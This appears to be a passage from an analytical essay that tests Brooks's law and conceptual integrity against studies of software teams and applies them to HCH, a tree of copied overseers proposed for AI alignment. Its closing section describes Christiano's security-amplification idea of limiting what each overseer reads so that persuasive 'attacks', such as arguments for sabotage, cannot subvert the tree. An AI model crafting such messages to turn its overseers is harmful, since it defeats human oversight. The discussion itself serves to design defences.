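| Scholtes's, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The results depended somewhat on the choice of projects, but far more on the method. Nearly all of Scholtes's large projects seemed to gain from having more people when analyzed with Sornette's method, while most of Sornette's projects seemed to do worse with more people when analyzed with Scholtes's method.

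Gut and Goldman could reproduce Sornette's figures only by throwing out every 250-day period in which the relationship between team size and output was not statistically significant. Weak relationships are the most likely to fail that test, so leaving them out makes the average relationship look stronger than it is.

The first months of a project distorted the results of Scholtes's method. A few programmers may work in private for years and then publish everything at once, so the record shows a tiny team with an enormous output, and everybody who joins later seems to lower productivity. Gote and colleagues had tried to avoid this by removing unusually large commits. When Gut and Goldman also removed such commits, they found that the early months still distorted Scholtes's method, perhaps because developers often import old code in small pieces. Gote's estimate of the productivity loss may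 therefore be too high as well.

Even with both corrections, Sornette's method showed gains in about 85 per cent of all the projects and Scholtes's in about 37 per cent. An obvious possible cause of the remaining difference is that one method counts a team over 5 days and the other over 295, but Gut and Goldman didn't test how much this contributes.

### Does the loss survive other tools?

*Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated Gote's analysis on some of the same projects, using four different programs to extract the data. It used three of the measures of output, and output per person fell with team size on all three, whichever program extracted the data. A fault in one program is therefore unlikely to explain the loss.

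The size of the drop in output per person is much less certain. Hoess and colleagues found that doubling the team lowered the number of commits per person by 27 to 31 per cent, close to the result from Gote's own data for those projects. For Halstead effort, the same projects gave a loss of about 22 per cent with Gote's data and between 51 and 57 per cent with the new data. If output per person falls by more than half, the doubled team produces less in total. The new data therefore agree with a strong version of Brooks's law when output is measured by Halstead effort, but fall well short of it when output is measured by commits. Hoess and colleagues also found that the figures for collaboration varied widely with the program, so Gote's explanation of the conflict has weaker support than the finding that output per person falls.

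Small teams may be an exception. In *Collaboration drives individual productivity*, Murić and colleagues found a complicated relationship between group size and output among more than two million GitHub and Wikipedia users. According to Gut and Goldman's summary, output grew faster than team size in GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors, although the effect weakened above ten.

Murić and colleagues also calculated an "effective" team size, which is smaller when a few people do most of the work. If person i does a fraction fᵢ of the work, it is

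2^H, where H = −Σ fᵢ log₂ fᵢ

A team of four has an effective size of 4 if its members share the work equally, and about 2.6 if one does 70 per cent and the others do 10 per cent each. Productivity was higher when the effective size was lower, so the most productive arrangement was a few main developers with occasional help from others. Gut and Goldman noticed that this closely resembles the surgical team Brooks recommended. However, skilled developers may do more of the work on any team, which would produce the same pattern even if the arrangement had no benefit.

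### Three hundred developers on one project

Some open source advocates have argued that these projects escape Brooks's law because their code is modular. Developers can work on separate parts, as Parnas proposed, so most pairs of them never need to coordinate. Capiluppi and Adams tested this argument in 2009 on KDE, a large collection of free software, in *Reassessing Brooks' Law for the Free Software Community*.

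Capiluppi and Adams used the record of changes to KDE from 1997 to 2007, divided into two-week periods. They linked developers who had worked on the same file, with stronger links for those who had shared more files. They then calculated the average strength of the paths connecting developers, which they called compaction.

Compaction was fairly high with fewer than ten developers and about half as high with 50 to 230. Capiluppi and Adams credited the drop to good management and to dividing the project into teams. With more than 250 developers, compaction rose again, sometimes to six times the early level, probably because some developers worked in several teams and connected them. They concluded that Brooks's Law holds for the small core of a project but not for everyone around it.

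Their results support the claim about modular code better than the claim about the core. A project that grew from ten people to more than 200 with weaker links between them clearly didn't need every pair to work together. But strong links among ten developers don't show that an eleventh would have slowed them down. The authors also recognised that sharing a file is a poor measure of communication, since people talk by e-mail and in chats. They did not measure output, and they left the question of how long newcomers take to become productive for later research.

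### Larger teams and late additions

Nearly all of this work compares large teams with small ones, whereas Brooks's law is about adding people to a team that is already late. The effects of the two can easily differ, because a team of ten that has worked together from the start has no newcomers to train and no work to redivide. It may do well even if a team of five would suffer badly from doubling in size in the last month of its project.

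In open source, people also choose which projects to join. A program that is improving quickly may attract contributors, while a company is more likely to add people to a project in trouble. Volunteers seldom have a deadline, and a project without one can't be late in Brooks's sense.

A direct test would take late projects, add people to half of them at random and compare when they finish. Companies would have to let chance decide how they staff their most urgent work, which probably explains why the evidence consists mostly of simulations and non-randomized comparisons. *A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law* (2019) argues that newcomers also disturb a group's psychological development, but recommends studying this effect in projects that add people late.

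Brooks's Law is not true of every late project, since Stutzke's project doubled its staff and met its date. The law almost certainly holds near the end of a project, because newcomers who need a month of training can't help with work that will be finished in three weeks. In between, the result depends on how much time is actually left and how much work it takes to divide the job again. Brooks rightly complained that the simulations left out the work of redividing, but he never measured it either.

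The evidence that communication slows large teams is weaker than the evidence that newcomers do. Every newcomer has to learn the job, and even McConnell disputed only how long that takes. But Stutzke could leave communication out of his model, and KDE kept growing after it had split into teams that shared fewer files. If the time lost to communication depends mainly on how people divide the work, a good division matters more than the number of people.

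## Whether coherent designs come from one designer

Researchers have no agreed way to measure conceptual integrity, so the evidence about where it comes from is indirect. It consists of interviews with designers, counts of faults and the histories of a few well-known systems.

Even the meaning of "conceptual integrity" is uncertain. Perez De Rosso and Jackson (2013), in *What's Wrong with Git?*, complain that Brooks never really defined it, and they found two different ideas in his later writing. One is that a design should follow three principles: orthogonality (its functions are independent of one another), propriety (it has only the functions it needs) and generality (people can use each function in many ways). The blogging site Tumblr violated propriety when it asked anyone whose post ended in a question mark whether they wanted "answers", although readers could already comment. The other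 idea is uniform style, so that every part looks like the work of the same designer.

If conceptual integrity means uniform style, a single designer will produce it almost automatically, and Brooks's claim is close to true by definition. If it means following the three principles, one designer can easily fail and several might succeed. In a comment on Softpanorama, Arie van Deursen recalls a lecture in which Brooks proposed a much cruder test, that a coherent product has a fan club, unlike one designed by a committee.

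Most of the evidence also doesn't separate three roles of an architect: inventing the design, understanding all of it, and having the power to refuse changes. These take very different amounts of time, so the root of HCH might have time for one but not the others.

### Designers who knew the application

Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988), in *A field study of the software design process for large systems*, interviewed staff from 17 large projects. Most of the systems were military, and they usually took hundreds of people five years or more. The researchers looked at how individuals thought, how groups worked and how companies were run to find what lowered productivity and quality. They concentrated on three problems: few developers knew much about the application (the work that the software was for), requirements conflicted and kept changing, and communication broke down.

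Many projects had one or two people, usually senior system engineers, who took main responsibility for the design. On about a third of the 17 projects, one of these people had "remarkable control over project direction and outcome". Colleagues credited some of them with saving the system. They knew far more about the application than the other developers, and they could connect what it required with the structure of the software. Such knowledge was expensive, and one person quoted in the study said, "Someone had to spend a hundred million dollars to get that knowledge".

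These interviews give Brooks some support, but people often explain a success by crediting one person. On about two-thirds of the projects, nobody had that much control, and interviews alone can't show whether those systems were less coherent.

HCH has an advantage over a company here, because it can copy somebody who already knows the application. Ralph Johnson, in *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, a wiki page about the interviews, concluded that new hires can never replace senior people. If Hugh was a senior person, every copy of him added to HCH is one too.

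Knowledge of what a particular customer needs is harder to supply. Martine Devos, replying to Johnson, wrote that customers and developers sometimes begin to understand the problem only when they start building a solution and get feedback. An HCH tree won't get that feedback if it never shows anyone a half-finished system.

### Owners and faults in Windows

Faults are easier to count than incoherence. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) examined whether parts of Windows Vista and Windows 7 failed less often when one developer clearly owned them.

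Their components were the program files that make up Windows, such as drivers and shared libraries. For each component, they calculated the share of changes each developer had made, and they used the top developer's share as a measure of ownership. A developer with less than 5 per cent of the changes was a minor contributor, and one with more was a major contributor. If one developer made 60 of a component's 100 changes, another made 20 and ten others made two each, the component has 60 per cent ownership, two major contributors and ten minor ones.

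In both versions of Windows, components with many minor contributors and no strong owner tended to have more faults before release and more failures afterwards. A method that predicts faults from who contributed to what performed much worse when Bird and colleagues left out the minor contributors.

Their explanation, which Alberto Bacchelli reproduces in *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*, is close to Brooks's. They suspected that spreading the work across many developers leads to communication breakdowns, conflicting goals, and inconsistent interfaces and meanings. But they counted faults, and a program without faults can still be incoherent.

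Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a component with many faults needs many people to fix it. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, guarded against this by ignoring bug fixes when they measured ownership. They studied Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows, using single source files and directories of files instead of whole components, and again found that weak ownership went with more faults. Including the bug fixes hardly changed the results. When they used ownership alone to predict which files had faults, about 74 per cent of the files they flagged were faulty, but they flagged only 38 per cent of all the faulty files. It is still possible that the most difficult code attracts both more contributors and more faults.

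The pattern is weaker outside Microsoft. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found it in the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser as well as in Windows Vista, but its strength varied. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* covered seven Java projects, and fewer than half showed a significant link even on the most favourable measure. Greiler and colleagues objected that its 5 per cent threshold makes little sense for a single file, which may have only two or three contributors, and used 50 per cent instead.

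*On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foucault, Teyton and colleagues, 2015) returned to the question with better data than the same team's Java study. The team chose seven projects in six programming languages and read through the changes by hand to find the real bug fixes. This time they found a link between ownership and faults, but a module's length, the number of recent changes and the number of developers were all more important for predicting faults than ownership. Greiler and colleagues likewise found that the number of contributors was one of their two most useful measures. The harm may therefore come from having many contributors, whether or not one of them is clearly in charge.

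Researchers even disagree about what one of the studies found. *Ownership, Experience and Defects* (Rahman and Devanbu, 2011) looked at who had written individual lines of code. Bird and colleagues described its findings as similar to their own, while Foucault and colleagues cited them as evidence for shared ownership, because the lines involved in faults tended to come from a single developer. Both readings could be right, since a component may benefit from an owner who knows it well while each line benefits from a second person's attention.

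Even on the most favourable reading, these studies don't support having one architect for a whole system. Windows consists of thousands of components with different owners. The results fit Brooks's surgical teams, with one person in charge of each piece, better than his system architect.

These findings are also a problem for HCH, where no node stays with a component for long. If 1,000 nodes each make one change to a component, all of them are minor contributors and the largest share is 0.1 per cent. Bird and colleagues thought minor contributors do harm because they lack experience with the component, and a fresh node has no such experience.

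### A newspaper archive and teams of four

In the trial that impressed Brooks, a surgical team built a system for searching the New York Times's archive of clippings. Terry Baker of IBM described the trial in 1972. A chief programmer, in the surgeon's role, designed the system and wrote its central parts with the support of a small team. They produced about 83,000 lines of code in 22 months with about 11 man-years of work, and Baker reported very few faults.

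It was a single project, and Baker worked for the company that had invented the method and built the system. The team adopted several other new practices at the same time, such as structured programming, which restricts how a program can jump from one place to another. Nobody can tell how much of the success came from having a chief programmer, from the other practices, or from choosing very good people.

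Brooks had more cases to draw on as a teacher, although they were much smaller. By 1995 he had taught a software engineering laboratory more than 20 times, and had come to insist that student teams as small as four choose a manager and a separate architect. He published no comparison of teams with and without an architect, so this rule rests on his judgement as a teacher.

The example of four-person student teams is still informative. Such a team has only six pairs of people who might need to communicate, so if it needs an architect, the reason can't be that communication has become unmanageable. A student architect also has no more experience of the system than the other three. If naming one helps from the first week, the benefit must come from having somebody whose job is to settle disagreements, and any node can have that authority as soon as the root appoints it.

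### Linux and the Internet protocols

Linux, the operating system that Linus Torvalds began in 1991, has thousands of contributors. Torvalds has long had the final say on which changes go into its kernel, the core of the system, but he didn't design most of it. Other people propose changes, and maintainers of particular areas check them and pass them up to him. In GitHub's interview *Git turns 20* (2025), Torvalds says that he now just merges other people's code. Linux did everything he needed within its first year, and it has kept growing because hardware changes and other people need more from it.

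A root could work in roughly this way, accepting or refusing what the nodes below send up. But Torvalds had an advantage that the root of a new design lacks, because Linux took its main ideas from Unix, an older operating system. In the same interview, he describes the Unix philosophy as a few simple concepts, such as treating everything as a file and connecting programs so that one passes its output to the next. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie had worked out most of these ideas at Bell Labs around 1970. Linux therefore shows that someone can protect a design without having invented it, but not that thousands of people can produce a coherent design from nothing.

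Torvalds also depends on choosing the right people. He looks for what he calls taste, which he judges by the changes people write and how they react to other people's code. Before choosing a successor on another project, he watched the candidate for about three months. The root of an HCH tree can skip this selection because its nodes already share its taste. But if the root's taste is poor, there is no maintainer with better taste to correct it.

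The Internet's core protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange data, had no equivalent of Torvalds for most of their history. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published the basic design in 1974, and a growing group of researchers revised it over several years. In the original version, a single protocol, TCP, moved data between networks and made sure that all of it arrived in order. Jon Postel, a member of the group, objected in 1977 that these were separate jobs. The group then split TCP in two, so the new Internet Protocol carries the data and TCP checks that it arrives.

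Here, several people made a design more coherent than its inventors left it. In the terms that Perez De Rosso and Jackson take from Brooks, the change improved orthogonality, because a program that needs speed more than completeness, such as one for live speech, can now use the Internet Protocol without TCP. Since 1986 the Internet Engineering Task Force has developed the standards. Anyone can take part, working groups look for rough consensus instead of voting, and a steering group approves the results.

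Still, the open process began with a design by two people, which is well within Brooks's "very small number". Each protocol also works without most of the details of the others. The designer of a new kind of network doesn't need to know what people will send over it, so most of the later designers had little to coordinate. A library's lending system is harder to divide, because one due date affects borrowing, renewals and reservations.

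### How Git became confusing

Git suggests that a single inventor is not enough to make a design coherent. Git is a version control system, a program that records changes to files so that people can recover old versions and combine their work. Torvalds thought about the problem for four months before writing the first version in 2005, and he had it working well enough for Linux after about ten days. He says that two or three fundamental ideas drove the project, one of which was to protect all the stored data with a code that reveals any corruption. The first version had about 10,000 lines. Junio Hamano, who soon took over from Torvalds, recalls in GitHub's *Celebrating 15 years of Git* (2020) that he read all of it in two hours and admired how simple it was.

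Eight years later, Perez De Rosso and Jackson found that Git puzzled even experienced developers. They blamed its concepts, especially the staging area, where Git keeps a copy of each file between the user's working version and the permanent record. If someone edits a file, adds it to the staging area, edits it again and then commits, Git records only the first edit, which is not what most people expect.

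They traced such surprises to all three of Brooks's principles:

| Principle | What goes wrong in Git |
|---|---|
| Orthogonality | The staged and working versions affect each other. Undoing a commit can, with some settings, also wipe out later edits to the working file. |
| Propriety | Most users don't need the staging area, but it complicates the simple act of committing a file. |
| Generality | Each branch, or separate line of development, has its own committed files, but all branches share one set of working files. Switching branches can therefore fail. |

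To get round the problem with branches, users can put unfinished work in yet another place, the "stash". Git also has two ways to mark a file that commits should leave out, each with its own commands. Perez De Rosso and Jackson couldn't find a clear definition of one of them, "assumed unchanged", in any popular guide.

Some of Git's confusing parts go back to Torvalds, although many people worked on it after him. Hamano remembers the early development as "a rather chaotic competition", in which people had to present a feature better than their rivals did and preferably finish it sooner. Other contributors added the stash in 2007, but the staging area was already in Torvalds's first version. Hamano would most like to change a notation that lets users ask for the difference between two versions as if it were a range from one to the other. This notation also goes back to Torvalds, who reused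 code from one command in another. Hamano can't remove it now because too many people have learned it.

A defender of Brooks could reasonably reply that Torvalds's few clear ideas were about how Git stores data, which Brooks would call implementation. Torvalds decided to write something that worked for him and not to care about anybody else, and he left most of the commands that ordinary users see to other people. Although Git had a single inventor for several months, its user interface never had an architect. A design produced by HCH could lack one too if the root settles the ideas it finds interesting and hands the rest down the tree.

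Perez De Rosso and Jackson also tried to show that a more coherent design was possible. They built Gitless, which runs on top of Git but has no staging area or stash and gives every branch its own working files. Students in their research group welcomed the loss of the staging area, although one missed being able to review only the files chosen for the next commit. In *Purposes, concepts, misfits, and a redesign of git*, Perez De Rosso and Jackson (2016) then checked whether the faults they had found in Git matched the questions users asked on Stack Overflow, and ran a small user test. Wilson (2016), in a review also titled *Purposes, Concepts, Misfits, and a Redesign of Git*, reports that participants found Gitless more satisfying and less frustrating than Git. There was no big difference in efficiency, difficulty or confusion, perhaps because all of them had used Git before and none had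 used Gitless.

This is about the most direct test of conceptual integrity so far, and the result is mixed. It also took two people who hadn't designed Git to work out what was wrong with it, long after thousands of contributors and users had grown used to its faults. Expert users were often defensive when they heard the criticism. Knowing a system thoroughly can evidently make its inconsistencies harder to see, which slightly favours fresh nodes.

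### Which stages Brooks would share

Thirty-five years after *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (2010) accepted in *The Design of Design* that teams now design most complicated things, and for good reasons. Engineering has become too specialised for one person to master, and even shampoo makers employ a mathematician to simulate how shampoo mixes. Companies also want to sell new products before their competitors do.

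Brooks still thought that nearly all great works had come from one mind or from two people working closely together. His examples include Homer, Bach, Michelangelo, and Gilbert and Sullivan. (Scholars still argue about whether Homer was one person.) But he started from works that were already famous, so his examples can't show how often a single designer fails. The computer scientist Dick Gabriel argued that Brooks had misread the history of another of his examples, the dome of Florence cathedral. Brooks acknowledged the limits of his method, calling the book "a few opinionated essays", and thought a science of design was impossible.

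He also gave a formula for what briefing adds to the cost of a shared design. If one person needs time l to learn what the design is for and time d to do the designing, the total work is l + d. For n people it is at least

nl + d

A single designer who needs one month of learning and nine of designing takes ten months. Ten designers would each need the month of learning, so the total work nearly doubles to 10 × 1 + 9 = 19 man-months. They could finish in about two months if the design divided perfectly, but Brooks doubted that any design does.

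Brooks thought that groups were good at finding out what users need, at suggesting alternatives early on, and at reviewing a design, because reviewers with different training notice different faults. He didn't want a group to choose the main concepts, which happens between the early suggestions and the review. One of his section titles is "Conceptual design, especially, must not be collaborative", though he accepted that two people could do it together.

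A tree can easily handle the stages of design that Brooks would divide among several people. Thousands of nodes can list what library members want, propose ways to lend books, or look for faults in a finished set of rules, although as reviewers, copies of Hugh lack the differences in training that make human reviewers useful. Brooks would have left the choice of concepts to the root, and he gave no reason to think that anyone can make that choice well in a day.

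### Inventing, understanding and refusing

On the New York Times project, the chief programmer invented most of the design, understood all of it and could refuse changes, so we can't tell from the project's success which of these roles mattered. The other evidence is stronger for some of the three roles than for others.

The only evidence about inventing designs comes from histories. One or two people thought of the main ideas in Unix, the Internet protocols and Git, and in each case the ideas were few enough to fit on a page, which suits a root with little time to write. But these are well-known successes, and Torvalds remarked that GitHub is full of dead projects that somebody started and abandoned. Even a page of ideas can take a long time to work out. Torvalds needed four months of thought for Git, after years of using another version control system and managing the changes to Linux.

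There is better evidence that understanding matters, at least when it is local. The interviews by Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe show that a project can depend heavily on someone who knows the application, and the studies of ownership suggest that a component suffers when most of its contributors hardly know it. Neither establishes that one person must understand an entire large system. Van Deursen recalls a single anecdote from a lecture by Brooks about such a person, the chief architect of the Global Positioning System, who had the whole system in his head and allocated spare nanoseconds to the parts of the software that needed slightly more time. Linux has lasted for more than three decades, although its features long ago went beyond what Torvalds himself needs.

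Linux is the best evidence that the power to refuse changes helps keep a design coherent, and Brooks's student teams also support this. Brooks briefly gave another example, the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*. He called it the product of a skilled team and doubted that his readers could name its chief designer, though they would know Hyman Rickover, the naval officer whose will got it built. But Git shows that this power isn't enough, since its concepts became confused even though Torvalds and then Hamano could refuse any change.

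The power to refuse doesn't have to belong to one person either. In 1995 Brooks praised companies that had given it to their teams. Jim McCarthy of Microsoft told him about teams of 30 to 40 people who owned a set of features, their schedule and their way of working, and who settled their own disputes. A retired head of IBM's software business said that small teams without central control had improved quality, productivity and morale. Brooks noticed that the team members thought they had somewhat less control than their managers claimed.

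Rejecting answers is the role that best fits the root's short day, because each rejection takes only a moment, but deciding which answers to reject takes longer. Torvalds could judge a proposed change against ideas that Unix users had tested for decades, and he knew from experience which maintainers to trust. When the tree is designing something new, the root has to judge answers using concepts it chose earlier that day.

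## How coordination costs change when branches cannot talk to each other

The root can refuse an answer quickly, but only after reading enough to know that it should. How much it must read depends on how the nodes below it coordinate their work. In weak HCH, a node can talk only to the node that asked its question and to the nodes it asks in turn, whereas people in the companies Brooks described can talk to anyone they need to.

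### Brooks's costs in a tree

Each of the costs that Brooks described changes in HCH, and one disappears:

| In a software team | In ideal HCH |
|---|---|
| Up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs of people have to coordinate | n − 1 channels, one between each node and its parent |
| Steps that have to happen in order take months | No delay, because answers arrive at once |
| Dividing the work again wastes some of it | Waste is harmless, but somebody has to find the better division |
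| Newcomers need training | Every node is a newcomer |

A tree of n nodes has n − 1 channels because every node except the root has exactly one parent. If the root has ten children, each of those has ten, and each of those has ten more, the tree has 1,111 nodes and 1,110 channels. A company of 1,111 people has 616,605 pairs. No node in the tree is connected to more than eleven others.

Companies usually draw their organisation as a tree too. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks explained this shape by authority, since nobody can serve two masters. Communication forms a network, and he called the tree "a barely passable approximation" to it. Companies fill the gaps with committees, task forces and staff groups, but weak HCH has only the tree.

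Ideal HCH gains by removing delay. Brooks thought that lack of calendar time had ruined more software projects than all other causes combined. In ideal HCH, a thousand steps in a row take no longer than one, so nothing can be late and Brooks's law, taken literally, doesn't apply, though a single node can still run out of time.

Delay returns when anyone runs such a scheme. *SquidAgent* (2026) describes how AI agents working in parallel can take longer than agents working one after another. Each agent spends time rediscovering what the others already know, and somebody then has to fix the conflicts between their results. These two burdens closely resemble the training and communication that Brooks described.

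*When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) expresses the trade-off for AI agents as a sum,

W + αC

where W is the time that the longest chain of work takes, C is the total strength of the couplings between tasks given to different agents, and α says how much a unit of coupling costs. Larger pieces reduce C but increase W. In ideal HCH, W costs nothing, so by this formula the best plan would be to give the whole job to one node, which makes C zero. HCH divides work for a different reason, which is that one node doesn't have time to do it all.

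### When every worker is a newcomer

Suppose each node has t minutes and needs r of them to understand its question. The share of its time left for useful work is

(t − r)/t

A node with 15 minutes has two-thirds of its time left for useful work if understanding its task takes 5 minutes, and one-fifteenth if it takes 14. A tree that has to do 100 hours of useful work therefore needs 600 nodes in the first case and 6,000 in the second. If understanding takes the full 15 minutes, no number of nodes is enough.

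Hugh can practise general skills in advance, but a design's goals and plan are new to every node, and the time needed to learn them doesn't shrink in proportion to the task. A node that decides only the contents of an overdue notice still needs to know the library's goals.

One way to give a node context is to send it the history of its question. In a comment on Christiano's post on HCH, Vaniver suggested passing down the whole chain of questions, partly to catch circles in which A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. If each of nine levels adds 50 words, a node at the bottom has 450 words to read. That takes less than two minutes at 250 words a minute, but understanding why each question led to the next may take far longer. Ought's relay experiments were an early attempt to see how much this matters.

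Briefing also takes up the parent's time. A parent with 15 minutes and ten children has 90 seconds per child to write a question and read the answer, with no time left to understand the question it was given. At 40 words a minute, it could spend a minute typing a 40-word question and half a minute reading a 125-word reply. A longer question might save the child several minutes of confusion, but the parent doesn't have time to write ten of them. Pointers help because the parent can write the shared background once.

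### Where the communication goes

Removing communication channels between branches does not reduce the number of couplings between their work. Brooks gave the example of a programmer writing a function that loads pieces of a program into memory. The programmer runs into problems and makes the function slower, relying on statistics showing that programs will rarely use it. Meanwhile, a colleague is designing a major part of the system's supervisor to depend on that function's speed.

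In a company, the two programmers could avoid conflicting choices with one telephone call. In weak HCH, only a node above both of them can see that their choices conflict. The nearest such node is their lowest common ancestor, which is the root if they work under different branches of the root.

An invented example shows how much can end up there. Suppose that a design has 1,000 parts, one for each node at the bottom of the 1,111-node tree, and 2,500 couplings, so that each part has five on average. If the couplings fall at random, a part is equally likely to be coupled to any of the 999 others, and 900 of those are under a different branch of the root. The root is then the lowest common ancestor for

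2,500 × 900/999 ≈ 2,250

couplings, or about 90 per cent of them. The ten nodes just below the root have about 23 each, and the hundred nodes below those have about 23 in total.

If describing a coupling takes 20 words, the root receives about 45,000 words. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through 3,750 in 15 minutes, so the root would need three hours to read them all. A root with a whole day could manage that, but not the 45 million words it would receive for a design with a million parts and still five couplings per part.

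The tree's 111 nodes above the bottom level could together read 416,250 words, far more than the 50,000 needed to describe every coupling, but nearly all of those 50,000 words go to one node.

Now suppose somebody divides the same design so well that only 2 per cent of the couplings cross between the root's branches. The root has 50 couplings to settle. It can read a 1,000-word description of them in four minutes, which leaves 11 minutes to decide, or about 13 seconds for each coupling.

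Each branch still has 245 couplings inside it. If those fall at random within the branch, about 223 reach the node at its head. Describing them takes about 4,450 words, more than that node can read in its 15 minutes. The work therefore has to be divided well at every level, and the root chooses only the first division.

All these figures are illustrative assumptions. Many real couplings never cause a conflict, but even if only one in ten does, the root has 225 conflicts to settle in the random case, which comes to 4,500 words. Somebody also has to compare the parts to find out which couplings cause conflicts.

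Couplings slow people down even when they can talk freely. Brooks reported figures from Joel Aron of IBM on nine large systems. Programmers produced about 10,000 instructions per man-year where there were very few interactions, 5,000 where there were some and 1,500 where there were many. Programs with many interactions are probably harder in other ways, so the interactions may not account for the whole difference.

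### Summaries, referees and shared rules

Each branch could send the root a summary instead of a list. Ten summaries of 300 words take 12 minutes to read, but in the random case they allow little more than one word per coupling. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) uses "handoff tax" to mean what a team of AI agents loses when one compresses information for another. In the paper's model, dividing a task is worthwhile once this loss is smaller than the harm of making one agent work with a very long text. A node without time to read the whole design has to accept the loss, however large it is.

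The root could also delegate the conflicts. Ten branches make 45 pairs, so it could assign 45 new nodes as referees, each with pointers to two branches. Each referee would consider 50 couplings, or 1,000 words. If each one reported back in 20 words, the root would read only 900 words.

The rulings can conflict too. In the library example, one referee settles renewals against borrowing and another settles renewals against reservations, and neither knows what the other has decided about renewals. Suppose that each ruling causes q new conflicts on average. The total number of conflicts is then

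2,250 × (1 + q + q² + …) = 2,250/(1 − q)

as long as q is less than 1. If q is 0.1, the second round has 225 conflicts and the third about 23, so the process soon ends. If q is 1 or more, it can go on for ever. Referees work well, then, when each dispute is fairly separate from the rest. They work badly on a design where changing one thing usually means changing something else.

Setting rules is the least time-consuming way for an architect with 15 minutes to help, because one rule can settle many couplings before they cause any conflict. According to *SquidAgent*, AI models that divide a task tend to record the explicit dependencies but overlook shared naming, formatting and broad design decisions, which a single agent would settle as it went along. If the root decides once how the system writes dates, that settles every coupling that is only about date formats.

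Nodes can sometimes agree on a rule without the root. Ought suggested saving each answer and reusing it whenever the same question comes up, so that nobody repeats the work. This would also make separate branches consistent. If two branches of the library tree both ask "At what time does the last day of a loan end?", they get the same answer, even though neither knows the other exists. But both have to think of asking the question, and they have to word it the same way. Hugh could prepare a list of standard questions in advance, but it would cover dates and names better than problems peculiar to one design.

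### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. The version of the example with few couplings between branches fits this description.

He illustrates this with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

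Simon concluded that the subsystems of such systems behave almost independently of one another in the short run and depend on one another only in an aggregate way in the long run. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to follow the building's long-run behavior.

Both properties would suit HCH well, because the first lets branches work without talking to each other and the second lets a parent understand a branch from a brief report. Memory limits are a good example, since each node can report one number and its parent only has to add up these numbers.

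The managers of OS/360 set a memory limit for each component but no limit on how often it could fetch data from disk. Programmers who exceeded their memory limit split their programs into pieces that the computer loaded from disk when needed. The components affected each other only through the total number of disk fetches, which nobody was adding up. They were all within their targets, so nobody worried until a simulation showed a compiler handling only five statements a minute.

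Simon acknowledged that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all the systems one could imagine. He argued that they are nevertheless common in nature, and explained why with a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus has to assemble a watch in one go, and if the telephone rings, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then groups of ten groups, and finally joins ten of those into a watch. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption with each part, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation gives about 2,000.)

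Hora's watch has the same shape as the 1,000-part tree, and a node's time limit interrupts work much as phone calls interrupt the watchmakers. A group of ten parts stays together when Hora puts it down, so the next person needs to know only how it fits with other groups. Naur's compiler was more like Tempus's watch, because much of the knowledge that held it together was in the heads of group A.

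Hora had designed his watch to divide into stable parts before he started to build it. Simon's story shows how much work a good division saves, but gives little idea of how someone who had never seen a watch could find that division. His account of nature also depends on selection, because complicated things that can't form in stable stages mostly never form. The needs of a library that asks for a lending system haven't been selected this way, so they may not divide well.

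He also noticed an exception in the economy. Most industries have strong links with only a few others, but consumers buy from nearly all of them, so he had to treat consumption separately. Library borrowers are a similar exception because they deal with every part of the lending system, which couples parts that Parnas's modules would otherwise keep separate.

Recent work on AI agents supports Simon's emphasis on weak links. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that delegating to helper agents tended to help when the parts of a task had few links between them, while a single agent often did better on tightly coupled work. Performance peaked with a modest number of agents, and adding more agents or more levels of delegation didn't consistently improve it. These agents were not running ideal HCH, but the result gives little reason to expect that size alone will make up for a poor division of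 the task.

### How much an overseer may read

Even with a time limit, a node can read a few thousand words. Christiano came to think this might be far too many, for security reasons. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (William Saunders, 2018) explained the difference by describing two kinds of overseer, Saunders's term for the person whose copies make up the tree.

A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can look at as much of the question and the answers to sub-questions as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only inputs from a fixed, finite set, though it can pass on other information without looking at it, as with pointers. Saunders calculated that the set sizes Christiano had discussed correspond to about 10 to 38 words of typical English. If any word from a vocabulary of 10,000 could follow any other, the same sizes would allow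 only two to seven words.

Christiano wanted the restriction to guard against "attacks", which are messages, such as a clever argument for sabotage, that make a well-meaning person and all of that person's copies stop cooperating. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, he proposed breaking every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack. A tree could then deal with a dangerous message without any node reading enough of it to be persuaded.

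This works only if the simplest pieces are safe, so Christiano wanted a set of inputs small enough to test. Ten people who each wrote a query every 30 seconds, full time, would produce about two million a year. He suspected that if they made some effort to choose dangerous queries, they would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as by picking queries at random. At that rate, a search equivalent to 100 million random queries would take about three weeks to five years. He felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ queries contained no attack, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, which nobody could test. The upper end of Saunders's range, 38 words, is therefore a size Christiano already considered dangerous.

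The tree loses some of Hugh's abilities under this restriction. A bilingual person translates a sentence by reading all of it, often without being able to explain how. If no node may see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds of division the advice may be no better than "look in a dictionary." Christiano accepted this loss, hoping the tree could learn to use outside experts safely. He left open whether enough copies of such an "impoverished overseer" could still become arbitrarily capable.

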